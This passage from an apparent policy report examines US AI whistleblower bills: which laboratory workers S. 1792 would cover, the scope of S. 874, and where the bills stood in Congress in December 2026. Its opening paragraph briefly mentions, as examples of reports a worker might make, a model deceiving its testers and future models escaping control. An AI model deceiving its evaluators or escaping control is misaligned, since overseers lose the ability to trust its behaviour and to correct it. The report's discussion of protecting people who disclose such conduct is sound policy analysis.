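Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, which some AI safety researchers fear most. A worker who reports that a model deceived its testers on particular dates has a much better case than one who argues that more capable models will eventually escape control.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act appeals politically partly because its demands are modest. According to Sen. Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in June 2025 to back it, and Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial opposition from industry by then. Adding fines based on revenue, prison sentences and protection for leaks to the press would probably provoke such opposition. Clearer wording on dangers, equity and outside evaluators would fix more of the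 problem than those additions for each vote put at risk.

### Which laboratory workers the AI bills would cover

Grassley's bill would cover laboratory workers only when their concern involves AI, so it would not cover the technician's concern about the broken filter. It would cover a virologist as a contractor if a developer paid her to test whether its model can help make a pathogen, even if her main job is at a university.

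| Who reports | Would S. 1792 protect her? |
|---|---|
| Virologist paid by an AI company to test its model | Yes |
| Scientist at a private laboratory that ignores a specific danger from an AI tool for designing viruses | Probably |
| DNA screener whose company knows that its AI screening software misses dangerous orders | Possibly, though the company would say the danger comes from the DNA |
| DNA screener who reports that staff skipped an identity check | No, unless AI was involved |
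| Technician who reports a failed exhaust filter | No |

The bill may not cover employees of public laboratories. It defines an employer as a "person", a word that courts usually presume does not include a state or the federal government. A scientist at a state university might therefore have to rely on § 4712 even if her report was about AI.

Another bill, S. 874, could do more for laboratories that have federal money. It would protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to the Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026). The current contractor and grantee statutes excuse an employer that retaliates because an official with the necessary authority left it no choice. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, brought the bill to the Senate floor in April 2026. The bill would not help a privately funded laboratory with no federal contract.

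### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, so the request had not succeeded. The article does not identify an objector or say whether any objection was made on the floor or in private beforehand.

The defence bill was also stuck for much of the year. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 to 206. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate Armed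 Services Committee's version.

This does not rule out SA 6115. In several recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated a final text without a full Senate debate, and they can include proposals that never had a vote. On 1 December, members of Congress were still pressing to add restrictions on chip exports to this year's text, with the support of both party leaders in the House. Lau and colleagues do not mention the whistleblower amendment among the likely additions. At that date, it was therefore still unsettled whether the amendment would be included, and most of the attention was on the chip dispute.

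The FRONTIER Act had not passed either, and Trahan was still revising it. Like Grassley's bill, it must start again in January if Congress does not pass it before then.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and a new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members plans to help write AI bills. But 56 senators cannot end a filibuster, so a reintroduced whistleblower bill would still need Republican votes. Three of the six senators who introduced the bill in 2025 were Republicans.
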